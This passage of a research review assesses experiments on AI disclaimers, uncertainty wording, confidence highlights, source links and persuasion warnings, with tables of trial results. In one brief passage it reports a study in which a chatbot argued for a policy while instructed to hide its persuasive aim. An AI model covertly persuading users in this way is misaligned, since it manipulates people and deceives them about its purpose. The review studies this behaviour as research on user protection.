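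In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. On the samples where the AI was wrong, the groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The only significant difference was between the first and third groups, in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. People who had read nothing about accuracy followed the bad recommendations more as the task went on, while those who had read about the 20% error rate stayed cautious.

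The second experiment tested a general warning on 198 people recruited online. Before the task, one group read on a separate screen that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased or erroneous recommendations. When the AI was wrong, that group made errors on about 17% of samples, compared with about 30% for people who did not get the warning, a statistically significant difference (p = .005).

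The third experiment did not confirm the warning's benefit. It repeated the second with 243 people and the same warning, and added a group that never got AI advice. People who saw the warning made errors 32% of the time, against 35% for those who didn't. The group without AI made errors only 4% of the time, so even with a warning, people did far worse with the faulty AI than they would have alone. Combining the second and third experiments, weighted by group size, gives error rates of about 24% with the warning and 32% without it.

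Vicente and Matute still see some protection from the warning in the last phase of the third experiment, after the AI was turned off. People who had seen the warning made errors 15% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning and 6% for those who never had AI. Only the unwarned group's error rate differed significantly from that of the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which is the comparison that would show whether the warning helped.

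Most people in the third experiment already knew that the AI made mistakes, so a warning that AI can be wrong gave them little new information. About 85% of those who saw the warning and 81% of those who didn't said they had noticed errors, and both groups estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. They still followed about a third of the bad recommendations.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to judge chatbot answers. Each person read 18 answers to general-knowledge questions, of which six were genuine, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. In one set, the genuine answer described something as white, the subtle fabrication described it as "pale violet", and the obvious one described it as neon green and a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Half of the participants saw the tag "The responses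 may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" with every answer.

With the warning tag, people identified 31.8% of the subtle fabrications as inaccurate, up from 25.3%, and 57.4% of the obvious ones, up from 48.4%. Their ratings of genuine answers did not change, so the tag made people better at telling true answers from false ones rather than more suspicious of all answers. It had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared the fabricated answers. The tag may have been more effective because participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer. Nobody asks people to do this when they use a chatbot to plan a meal or write an email.

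### Why the trials disagree

The results conflict less when they are on one scale. The table below gives the odds ratio for following the AI, or for failing to spot its error, with a warning compared with no warning. A ratio below 1 favours the warning. Except for the medical trial, the ratios are simple calculations from the published group rates and don't account for several answers coming from the same person.

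| Trial | Outcome | No warning | Warning | Odds ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | Changed diagnosis | 15.3% | 15.9% | 1.09 | No |
| Bo and colleagues, law questions | Followed bad advice | 56% | 44% | 0.62 | Borderline (p = .05) |
| Bo and colleagues, beans (over half way) | Followed bad advice | 61% | 53% | 0.72 | No |
| Vicente and Matute, first ("20% wrong") | Error where the AI was wrong | 29% | 13% | 0.37 | In part |
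| Vicente and Matute, second | Error where the AI was wrong | 29.5% | 17% | 0.49 | Yes |
| Vicente and Matute, third | Error where the AI was wrong | 35% | 32% | 0.87 | No |
| Nahar and colleagues, subtle | Missed fabrication | 74.7% | 68.2% | 0.73 | Yes |
| Nahar and colleagues, obvious | Missed fabrication | 51.6% | 42.6% | 0.70 | Yes |

Every ratio except the medical trial's is below 1. The medical trial's confidence interval, 0.46 to 2.59, includes all the other ratios except the 0.37 for the "20% wrong" message. So although this trial seems to show that warnings fail, it is compatible with most of the benefits found elsewhere. A modest average benefit, tested in small samples, would produce roughly this mixture of significant and non-significant results. However, the outcomes differ too much to pool properly, and published trials may overstate the benefit if researchers leave disappointing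 ones unpublished.

Some of the remaining variation comes from how much people rely on AI to begin with. The medical students rarely followed ChatGPT, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. By contrast, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, without feedback on the AI's accuracy, it changed people's answers 89% of the time when they started with low confidence and, in a separate experiment, 44% of the time when they started with high confidence. But a warning can fail even when people rely on AI heavily. In the bean task, people in the control group moved at least slightly towards 85% of the bad estimates, and the disclaimer did not significantly change that. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the warning prevented few of the errors, though it could have prevented nearly all of them.

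A better explanation is that a warning's effect depends on whether people can find the error once they look for it. A general warning gives people a reason to be careful but no information about what is wrong. On a law question, a suspicious reader can reread the argument and perhaps see the flaw. Suspicion doesn't help much when people estimate the number of beans in a photographed jar, because many of the beans are hidden and can't be counted. The ambiguous medical cases had no definite error to find, and readers of the economics article had nothing to check it against.

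The results for fabricated answers fit this explanation. The warning led people to catch about one in six of the obvious fabrications they would otherwise have missed, but only about one in eleven of the subtle ones. Feedback about an AI's record works similarly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, among people who learned that the AI was consistently unhelpful, only those already very confident in their own answers stopped relying on it to any significant degree.

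Vicente and Matute's third experiment counts against this explanation, because its errors were the easiest to see, yet the warning made almost no difference. Other differences between the law and bean tasks also count against it. Bo and colleagues point out that the bean advice was longer and more detailed, so some people may have adopted it as a shortcut while others skipped it. A trial could separate these causes by using one task and advice of the same length, varying whether the errors are easy or hard to spot and whether people see a warning. Nahar and colleagues came closest to this, but they collected ratings rather than decisions.

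The wording of a warning probably matters less than it seems to. ChatGPT's own notice had no detectable effect in either trial that used it, while a direct reminder to verify did better on the law questions. Survey respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) also disliked phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct instructions such as "double-check for accuracy". But that survey measured preferences, not behaviour, and ChatGPT's notice already tells people to check. Both trials of the notice also used material in which people could not easily identify an error, so they can't show that the wording was at fault. When Vicente and Matute compared two wordings, the effects of "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly. The same general warning worked in their second experiment but not in their third.

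A lack of prominence can't explain the medical result either, because the warning in that trial was prominent. But a small line under a chat box is easier to miss than the warnings in these experiments, which appeared on a separate screen, at the end of a reply or as a tag beside the answer. That is a good reason to expect less from warnings in ordinary use. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) cites earlier research in which a warning's effect depended on its placement, salience and framing.

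None of the trials varied how often people saw the warning. Vicente and Matute showed theirs once before 60 samples, and Nahar and colleagues showed theirs with all 18 answers. Both approaches produced a benefit in at least one experiment. No trial followed the same people for weeks, so it is unclear how much habituation would weaken the effect. Errors were also common in the trials. Half of the advice in Bo and colleagues' study was bad, and two thirds of the answers in Nahar and colleagues' study contained fabrications. People whose chatbot is usually right have less reason to keep heeding a warning that it may be wrong.

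### How far the 2026 review is right

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have "the weakest and most mixed effects" of the interventions they examined. They are more favorable toward source links and toward descriptions of where a system tends to fail.

The review supports its verdict on warnings with two studies, the medical trial and the experiment with the economics article. It cites the second for the longer passage that lowered trust, which did far more to discredit AI than an ordinary disclaimer does. Neither study gave people an error they could easily identify. The review's main table also lists the experiment on law questions and beans, with a note that its interventions generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. The note doesn't mention that the disclaimer did improve it on the law questions. The review omits the classroom experiment,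 the tissue-sample experiments and the study of fabricated answers. Some of these omissions are understandable, since the review concerns people who use an organisation's AI to get something done, which is different from rating trivia answers.

It is fair to call the evidence "mixed", with or without the missing studies, but "weakest" is harder to defend because it ranks warnings against interventions that researchers mostly tested on other people doing other tasks. The law and bean experiment did test a disclaimer alongside two other changes to the same answers. The disclaimer had the highest ARR of the three on the law questions, and on the bean task at the two stricter thresholds. But Bo and colleagues compared each intervention only with the control group, so their results don't establish that the disclaimer was better than the other two.

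The review also argues that warnings alone are unlikely to get people to rely on AI appropriately, and the trials more favourable to warnings support this. People who saw the disclaimer still followed 44% of the bad advice on the law questions, and those who saw a tag on every answer still missed more than two thirds of the subtle fabrications.

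## How people notice and interpret AI disclaimers

Most trials of general warnings recorded what people did with AI advice, but they give little information about whether people read the warning or what they thought it meant. Other experiments ask people what they remember, how much they trust the AI and what they intend to do. The answers can help explain why a disclaimer works or fails, but people's attitudes may not match their behaviour. Students in the classroom trial by Bo and colleagues started with low trust in chatbots' accuracy (3.15 out of 7) but still lost marks after using the AI tutor.

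### Noticing and remembering

Many people don't take in a disclaimer even when researchers show it to them. In a German experiment from October 2023, 508 adults read a conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen between a user and an invented chatbot called ChatAI. A randomly chosen group first saw a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources and possible quality problems. In a later check on whether participants remembered any information about the data sources, 55% failed.

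People can also notice a disclaimer but misread it. *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, a doctoral thesis by Henestrosa (2025), describes three experiments with Joachim Kimmerle on disclaimers for articles presented as written by AI. In the first, from November 2021, German speakers read a short text about automated writing. One version gave a basic description, and the other two added either the technology's strengths or its limitations. When asked immediately afterwards what the text had emphasised, 284 of the 657 people recruited answered incorrectly. They had only just read the text, so many probably saw it but misunderstood it. Participants tended to think that even the basic description emphasised the technology's strengths.

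A field experiment at a high school in Henan, China, used eye tracking, which measures attention more directly than recall does. The 60 students saw no disclosure about AI, a simple one or a detailed one. The simple disclosure drew more attention, while the detailed one lowered overall engagement. With only about 20 students per group, the findings are tentative, but they suggest that adding detail to make a notice more informative may make some readers less engaged.

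### Effects on trust

The sunscreen disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. The estimated effect on credibility was roughly 0.12 standard deviations. The experiment had enough participants to detect a difference of about 0.3, so it is fairly good evidence against a moderate effect, but not against a small one. Excluding the people who failed the recall check gave much the same result, although it left only about 230 participants, so inattention may not be the whole explanation.

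People's ratings were far more closely related to their existing attitudes towards chatbots than to the disclaimer. The chatbot's information was correct, so finding it less credible would not have been an improvement.

Jiawei Zhou and colleagues tested a much more demanding risk message in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. In the comparison group, 116 American adults saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards, each describing one risk of language models, giving a sample health conversation and explaining what was wrong with the reply. They had to wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance and say whether they already knew the information. Everyone then read the same five ChatGPT conversations about health.

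Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the standard line (Cohen's d = −0.45, 95% CI −0.66 to −0.24). Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks (d = −0.26). Adding an explanation of why language models make such errors had a slightly smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

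Confidence about when to rely on AI averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, and the difference was not significant.

These cards were more like a short lesson than a disclaimer, and people had to pay attention to them to do the rating task. Every group saw some notice, so the experiment can't show whether the standard line lowers trust by itself. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading about the AI's faults, and the researchers did not test them again later. Nobody had to decide whether a particular answer was right, so participants who trusted the AI less were not necessarily better at judging when to trust it.

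### Differences between people and tasks

Zhou and colleagues measured AI literacy with two factual questions about language models. Among people who saw only the standard line, those with the lowest AI literacy trusted AI the most and were the most confident about when to use it. The cards lowered this group's trust the most, bringing it closer to that of better-informed people. Only people with high AI literacy were more confident with the cards. People who said they don't enjoy demanding thinking were less confident with them.

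The researchers planned 15 of these exploratory comparisons. After correction for that many tests, the link between literacy and the effect on confidence (p = .001) would remain significant, but the link with the effect on trust (p = .033) would not. A fall in confidence could also be good for a novice who was too sure of their judgment. To find out, researchers would have to compare people's confidence with the quality of their decisions.

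Participants also rated how comfortable they would feel using AI and using a traditional web search for five health tasks. The table shows how the preference for AI over search differed between people who saw the cards and people who saw only the standard line.

| Task | Difference in preference for AI (Cohen's d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Help with an impairment or condition | −0.30 | .008 |
| Answers to medical questions | −0.29 | .006 |
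| Therapeutic mental-health support | −0.25 | .055 |
| Guidance on a healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | .441 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | .596 |

The effect on mental-health support was nearly as large as the two significant ones, so the clearer contrast is with lifestyle advice and companionship. Companionship was the only task for which every group preferred AI. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a chatbot's company because it is immediate and nonjudgmental, and that they feel these benefits more easily than they imagine the risks. A web search is also a poor substitute for company, so people may have preferred the chatbot whatever they thought of its accuracy.

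Participants' written comments help explain why trust fell but confidence did not rise. Many concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One already knew that AI could be wrong but "did not know how convincingly it could be presented as facts". Others decided that the risks applied to other people. One thought the examples looked worse than their own experience because they paid $20 a month for ChatGPT. Another took a privacy example to mean that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records, so even a detailed warning can create a new misconception.

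### Intentions to get a second opinion

Medical disclaimers usually advise people to consult a professional. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people whether they would seek a second opinion after reading each of 15 short chatbot replies, seven of which had a disclaimer. The replies were about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever.

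The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across replies with a disclaimer, and from 41% to about 88% across replies without one. Denecke and Gabarron conclude that disclaimers are not a dependable safeguard. The 41% figure is doubtful, however. According to the paper, at most 21% of participants were neutral about any reply without a disclaimer and at most 16% disagreed. With the 41%, that makes at most 78%, so more than a fifth of participants are unaccounted for.

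The comparison also mixes the effect of disclaimers with the quality of the advice. Only one of the seven replies with a disclaimer was inaccurate, compared with four of the eight without one. People may want a second opinion because a reply looks wrong. Among the replies with a disclaimer, the highest figure was for one that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", and 77% of participants judged it inaccurate. If people go to a doctor because the advice is bad, the larger number of inaccurate replies without disclaimers could hide a benefit of disclaimers.

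Other features of the study make its result hard to interpret. The wording of the disclaimers varied, and one was attached to a reply that already told the user to call emergency services. All participants saw the replies in the same order. Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without a clinician's review. The study therefore provides little evidence either way about disclaimers. It provides none about behaviour, since participants only said what they would do in imagined situations.

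In the study, some chatbot replies used tentative wording, such as "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", while others sounded certain. Participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded, out of 7. Accurate replies averaged 5.4 when worded confidently and 5.3 when worded tentatively, while inaccurate replies averaged 4.0 and 4.1, respectively. The quality of the advice thus affected people's impression of the chatbot's confidence much more than words like "probably" did. Developers who soften the wording of an answer may believe that this warns readers, even though readers hardly notice the difference.

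Participants also trusted inaccurate advice much less, by about two points on the seven-point scale. But they recognized inaccurate advice only some of the time. The eye-strain reply was inaccurate, yet 36% of participants agreed that it was accurate.

### An alert, boilerplate or a sign of honesty

Someone who reads "AI can make mistakes" might take it as a warning and trust the answer less. They might instead ignore it as legal boilerplate, or take it as a sign of honesty and trust the AI more.

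Researchers can test these readings by comparing people's trust with and without a notice. If most people read the notice as an alert, trust should fall. If most see it as boilerplate, trust should stay the same whatever the wording. If most take it as a sign of honesty, trust should rise, and admitting specific weaknesses should raise it more than a neutral description or a list of strengths.

The sunscreen result is consistent with people treating disclaimers as boilerplate, and so is the finding by Spearing and colleagues that ChatGPT's notice did not significantly lower trust in AI. But people who never noticed the text would give the same ratings as people who dismissed it as legal protection. An experiment could distinguish these groups only by asking participants why they thought the notice was there.

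*The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory study by Neil Todkar, argues that people see disclaimers as a sign of honesty. Its 52 participants gave 378 sets of ratings for short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. The evidence for the honesty interpretation comes from participants' written comments. One said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar doesn't report how many people felt this way. The paper gives an average trust rating of 3.84 out of 5 for the AI paragraphs, but it doesn't compare paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, which would be necessary to support this interpretation.

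The study's influence ratings are no more informative. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion of each paragraph. The average was 3.23 for small text at the end, 3.26 for a banner at the top and 3.40 for bold text at the end, and placement had no statistically significant effect. Even with no disclaimer, the average was 3.12. A missing disclaimer can't influence anyone, so most of each score must come from something else, such as a habit of choosing the middle of the scale or a memory of disclaimers on earlier paragraphs.

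Todkar also sees signs of banner blindness in the AI paragraphs, which scored 3.11 with a top banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. The ratings are too noisy for a gap of 0.01 to support that conclusion. The study offers a testable hypothesis about honesty, but it doesn't establish that disclaimers increase trust.

The third experiment in Henestrosa and Kimmerle's *Always Check Important Information!* (2025) is a stronger test because it included a group that saw no disclaimer. In August 2024, German adults read a 261-word article by GPT-4 about social media and mental health. Beforehand, they saw either no information about the AI or one of four texts: a basic description, its strengths, its limitations, or both strengths and limitations. The basic description made no difference compared with no information. The text about limitations led to higher credibility ratings, as the honesty reading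 predicts, but so did the text about strengths.

Honesty can't easily explain both results, because listing strengths is not admitting weakness. People may find a system more credible after reading an explanation of it. Henestrosa cites earlier work suggesting that transparency can act as a credibility cue, whatever the quality of the explanation. The effect is probably small, since according to the published summary, disclaimer type had no reported effect on perceptions of the text in any of the experiments and only minor effects on perceptions of the author.

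The exclusions in the third experiment are another reason for caution. Of the 1,031 people who completed it, only 512 remained in the analysis, and about 150 of those removed had misremembered which disclaimer they saw. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but removing people for what they remember afterwards can undo that. If the longer disclaimers were harder to recall, the people who remained in those groups would have been unusually careful readers. They may also have rated a well-written article as more credible, which would raise the scores even if the disclaimer had no effect.

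An earlier experiment in the series, with 409 Americans in July 2022, suggests the opposite. Participants read an article about the harm done by fat-shaming. When the byline named only an AI as the author, a text about AI's limitations significantly lowered the author's credibility, from 6.32 with a basic description to 5.51 (p = .038), as one would expect if readers treated the text as a real alert. When the byline added that a human had checked and revised the article, the difference disappeared. Readers may have assumed that the human had caught the AI's mistakes.

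Henestrosa and Kimmerle also cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues (2024), which compared several types of disclaimer and found no effect on trust. This counts equally against a large honesty effect and a strong alert. But if a notice makes some people more trusting and others more wary, their ratings could cancel out in the average.

In the Henan experiment, a simple disclosure raised trust in chatbots but lowered trust in news content and willingness to share it. Some people in some settings may therefore take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. This would matter most if it led them to follow more bad advice, but the trials that measured reliance have so far not found that disclaimers do this.

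### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some US states require companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders could distress people who are already isolated. They draw on studies in which people became attached to a companion they knew was a machine, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Some people confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and expect it not to judge them, and confiding can strengthen attachment. Other research found that users felt supported by a chatbot but sad that it wasn't a person. These findings make the concern plausible, but they don't come from experiments comparing people who received reminders with people who did not. For the most serious risk they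 raise, that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, the researchers draw on one young person's final message. They want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them, according to Michigan State University (2026), which describes the paper as a commentary. They do not reject all reminders, and suggest that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations.

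## Warnings tied to a particular answer or risk

A warning on a particular answer, such as "I'm not sure" or a red highlight, can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it appears mostly on wrong answers and people respond to it. Other warnings name a particular risk, such as a type of question the system handles badly or an attempt to persuade.

### Caution and discrimination

A warning can make people more cautious, so that they follow fewer answers, whether right or wrong. It can also improve discrimination, which means widening the gap between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones.

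A fixed notice mainly changes how cautious readers are overall, because it gives no information about any single answer. It can help readers tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones only when they supply that information themselves, as people seem to have done when Nahar and colleagues asked them to judge chatbot answers that all carried the same warning tag.

An invented example shows what a well-placed alert adds. An AI system gives 200 answers, 160 right and 40 wrong, and 40 of the 200 carry an alert. People follow 90% of the answers without an alert and 40% of those with one. The two halves of the table differ only in which answers carry the alerts.

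| | Random alerts: right answers | Random alerts: wrong answers | Targeted alerts: right answers | Targeted alerts: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 32 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| No alert | 128 | 32 | 150 | 10 |
| Followed | 128 | 32 | 139 | 21 |
| Share followed | 80% | 80% | 87% | 53% |

Without alerts, people would follow 144 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Random alerts stop them from following 4 of the wrong answers, but also 16 of the right ones. A general warning that lowered the share of answers people follow from 90% to 80% would have the same effect. Targeted alerts stop them from following 15 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones.

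Researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the curve, or AUC. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence score. With $N_R$ right answers, $N_W$ wrong ones and confidence scores $c$,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W}\sum_{i=1}^{N_R}\sum_{j=1}^{N_W} I(c_i > c_j)$$

where $i$ runs over the right answers, $j$ runs over the wrong ones, and $I$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If ties count as half, the random alerts in the example score 0.5 and the targeted ones 0.84.

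### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used the AUC to compare a model's internal confidence with people's judgments of its answers. Participants saw a question and the model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

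In another round with 179 people, each explanation opened with words like "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers spread these openings evenly over the questions, regardless of the model's actual confidence. People believed the wording and gave lower estimates when the model sounded unsure. But because the wording carried no information, their AUC averaged only 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence.

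Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. These estimates better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones for all three models.

| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people, ordinary explanations | AUC of people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
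| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

People's estimates also moved closer to the models' real accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the average gap fell from 26 percentage points to 15.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best results from the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649, which is still better than 0.589 but represents only a little over half the gain from the chosen cut-offs. On the other hand, no participant used a system with reliable wording throughout, so nobody could learn that its expressions of uncertainty were meaningful.

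Matched wording helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it did not help them answer more multiple-choice questions correctly. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so to improve on an answer they knew was doubtful, they would have needed a way to check it.

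### Expressions of uncertainty when people can check

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource, including a web search. Three of the four groups also saw replies from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of those groups, half of the replies, chosen at random, opened with an expression of uncertainty, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…").

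| | AI, no uncertainty | AI, first person | AI, impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person expressions of uncertainty significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal ones had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. The breakdown by whether the AI was right or wrong comes from an exploratory analysis.

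Random alerts in the invented example made people reject right and wrong answers alike. Here, uncertain wording added at random reduced over-reliance without lowering accuracy on the questions the AI got right. This is probably because the wording prompted people to look things up, which helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the uncertain replies and 23% of the others.

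The AI was wrong half the time, so the experiment favoured caution. Yet people who saw first-person uncertainty still went wrong on more than half of the questions the AI got wrong. People without the AI did much better on those questions, and 93% of their answers drew on a web search, compared with 19% in the group whose AI never expressed doubt. Product teams may also dislike that first-person uncertainty lowered people's stated willingness to use the system, which was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the group that saw no uncertainty.

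A much larger experiment tested labels on people who only read and rated an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw no indicator of reliability, and others saw source icons, a confidence label, a percentage or a phrase about how much sources agreed. The confidence level shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

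Answers with a high-confidence indicator got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for answers with a low-confidence indicator. The ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount, so high confidence raised an answer's credibility about as much as being correct did. It helped wrong answers at least as much as right ones, and the wrong answers included one that gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood-pressure drug.

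Because the labels were equally common on right and wrong answers, the experiment could not show how much accurate labels would help. The difference between high and low confidence was only about a sixth of a standard deviation, which suggests that even perfectly accurate labels of this kind might change few people's minds. But the participants had no decision to make and no chance to look anything up, and Kim and colleagues found their largest gains where people had both.

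### Highlights, sources and contradictions

The most impressive result for an answer-specific cue comes from a shopping task in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). In the task, 120 people chose between pairs of cars, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. They got the measurements from a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. A second group saw each measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw only the red highlights.

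The model's answers were mostly right for the first two pairs of cars and often wrong for the third. On that third pair, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green highlights and 53% of those who saw only red ones. Both differences were statistically significant. The highlights prompted checking mainly on the pair where the model was often wrong. Among people who began by directly asking the tool to compare the two cars, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up question on the third pair, up from 5 of 24 on the second. Of the 19 people with plain text who began this way, only 2 followed up on either pair.

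Spatharioti and colleagues designed the task to make this possible. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair, so errors tended to come with low confidence and a second query usually returned the right figure. The results show that people can use a good signal when checking is easy, though even under these favourable conditions more than 40% of people with highlights still chose the wrong car. They don't show how often a model's real errors carry low confidence. In the law-question experiment by Bo and colleagues, which did not arrange the errors this way, highlighting did not significantly improve appropriate reliance.

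Source links give people a way to judge a particular answer, even without a confidence score. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links and explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI system whose replies were right half the time.

| The reply contained | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference (percentage points) |
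|---|---|---|---|
| An answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people agreed with the wrong ones more than the right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike, so they made people less cautious overall. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, as a useful cue should.

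The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate, which is not always true of the links a chatbot supplies. Even so, 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time when they clicked and 24% when they didn't. The researchers could not assign clicking at random, so that gap may partly reflect the kind of person who clicks.

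Kim and colleagues also looked at contradictions inside the explanations. One reply stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so something else about those three questions could account for part of the difference. No explanation for a right answer contained one, so it is unclear how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer.

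### Descriptions of where a system fails

Developers often know from testing which kinds of case a system handles badly. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short warnings based on this knowledge. They had 225 people sort 30 items each in one of three tasks: detecting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's suggestions and read that it was 90% accurate. A third saw the same suggestions and, on 10 items, a note giving the AI's accuracy for that type of item. Those 10 items came from two categories in which the AI did much worse than usual.

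The notes could significantly raise the combined accuracy of the person and the AI, because people corrected more of the AI's errors on the items with a note and relied more on the AI for the remaining items, where it was more accurate. The size of the benefit depended on the task. A note adds little if the AI's mistakes are already obvious, and it can't help someone who knows the AI is wrong but can't identify the bird either. Each group in each task had only 25 people, so comparisons between the tasks are rough.

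Under the design-first argument, developers who know about a failure should fix it instead of describing it. Cabrera and colleagues reply that a fix is often slow or unreliable. Modern AI models learn from data, so developers can't simply rewrite the faulty part, and interviews with developers suggest that repairing one failure can cause others. The right training data may also be expensive or hard to find. On this view, the notes are a stopgap for known faults. They suit a product built for one task better than a general chatbot, whose developers would need a very long list of weaknesses. Cabrera and colleagues also advise keeping the notes few and simple, partly to limit habituation.

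### Warnings about persuasion

Two papers published in 2026 tested warnings about a different risk, that a chatbot may be trying to change people's minds. In their three experiments, a warning succeeded if it reduced the change in people's political attitudes. This differs from accepting fewer factual errors, because a chatbot can persuade people with true statements and a question about housing policy has no single correct answer.

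In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. An equivalence test ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Support rose by 6.3 points in another group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

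People had noticed the plain label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But it gave them little new information, because at least 98% of people in every group, including the group without a label, knew they had talked to an AI chatbot.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a similar reduction with a much less specific warning. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some participants read a short message saying that AI models make mistakes, can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

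Like "ChatGPT can make mistakes", the short warning was the same for everyone who saw it in a given experiment. A fixed message can therefore have a large effect if it alerts people to something they hadn't considered. But the effect fits the definition of a shift in caution. Every chatbot in the three experiments was trying to persuade, with no balanced or helpful conversation for comparison, so the warnings might reduce the influence of accurate information just as much. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in trust in generative AI generally, which is mildly reassuring, but they call for research on whether warnings make people more discerning or merely more sceptical. They also caution that the effect may differ for factual beliefs.

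### Errors that carry no mark

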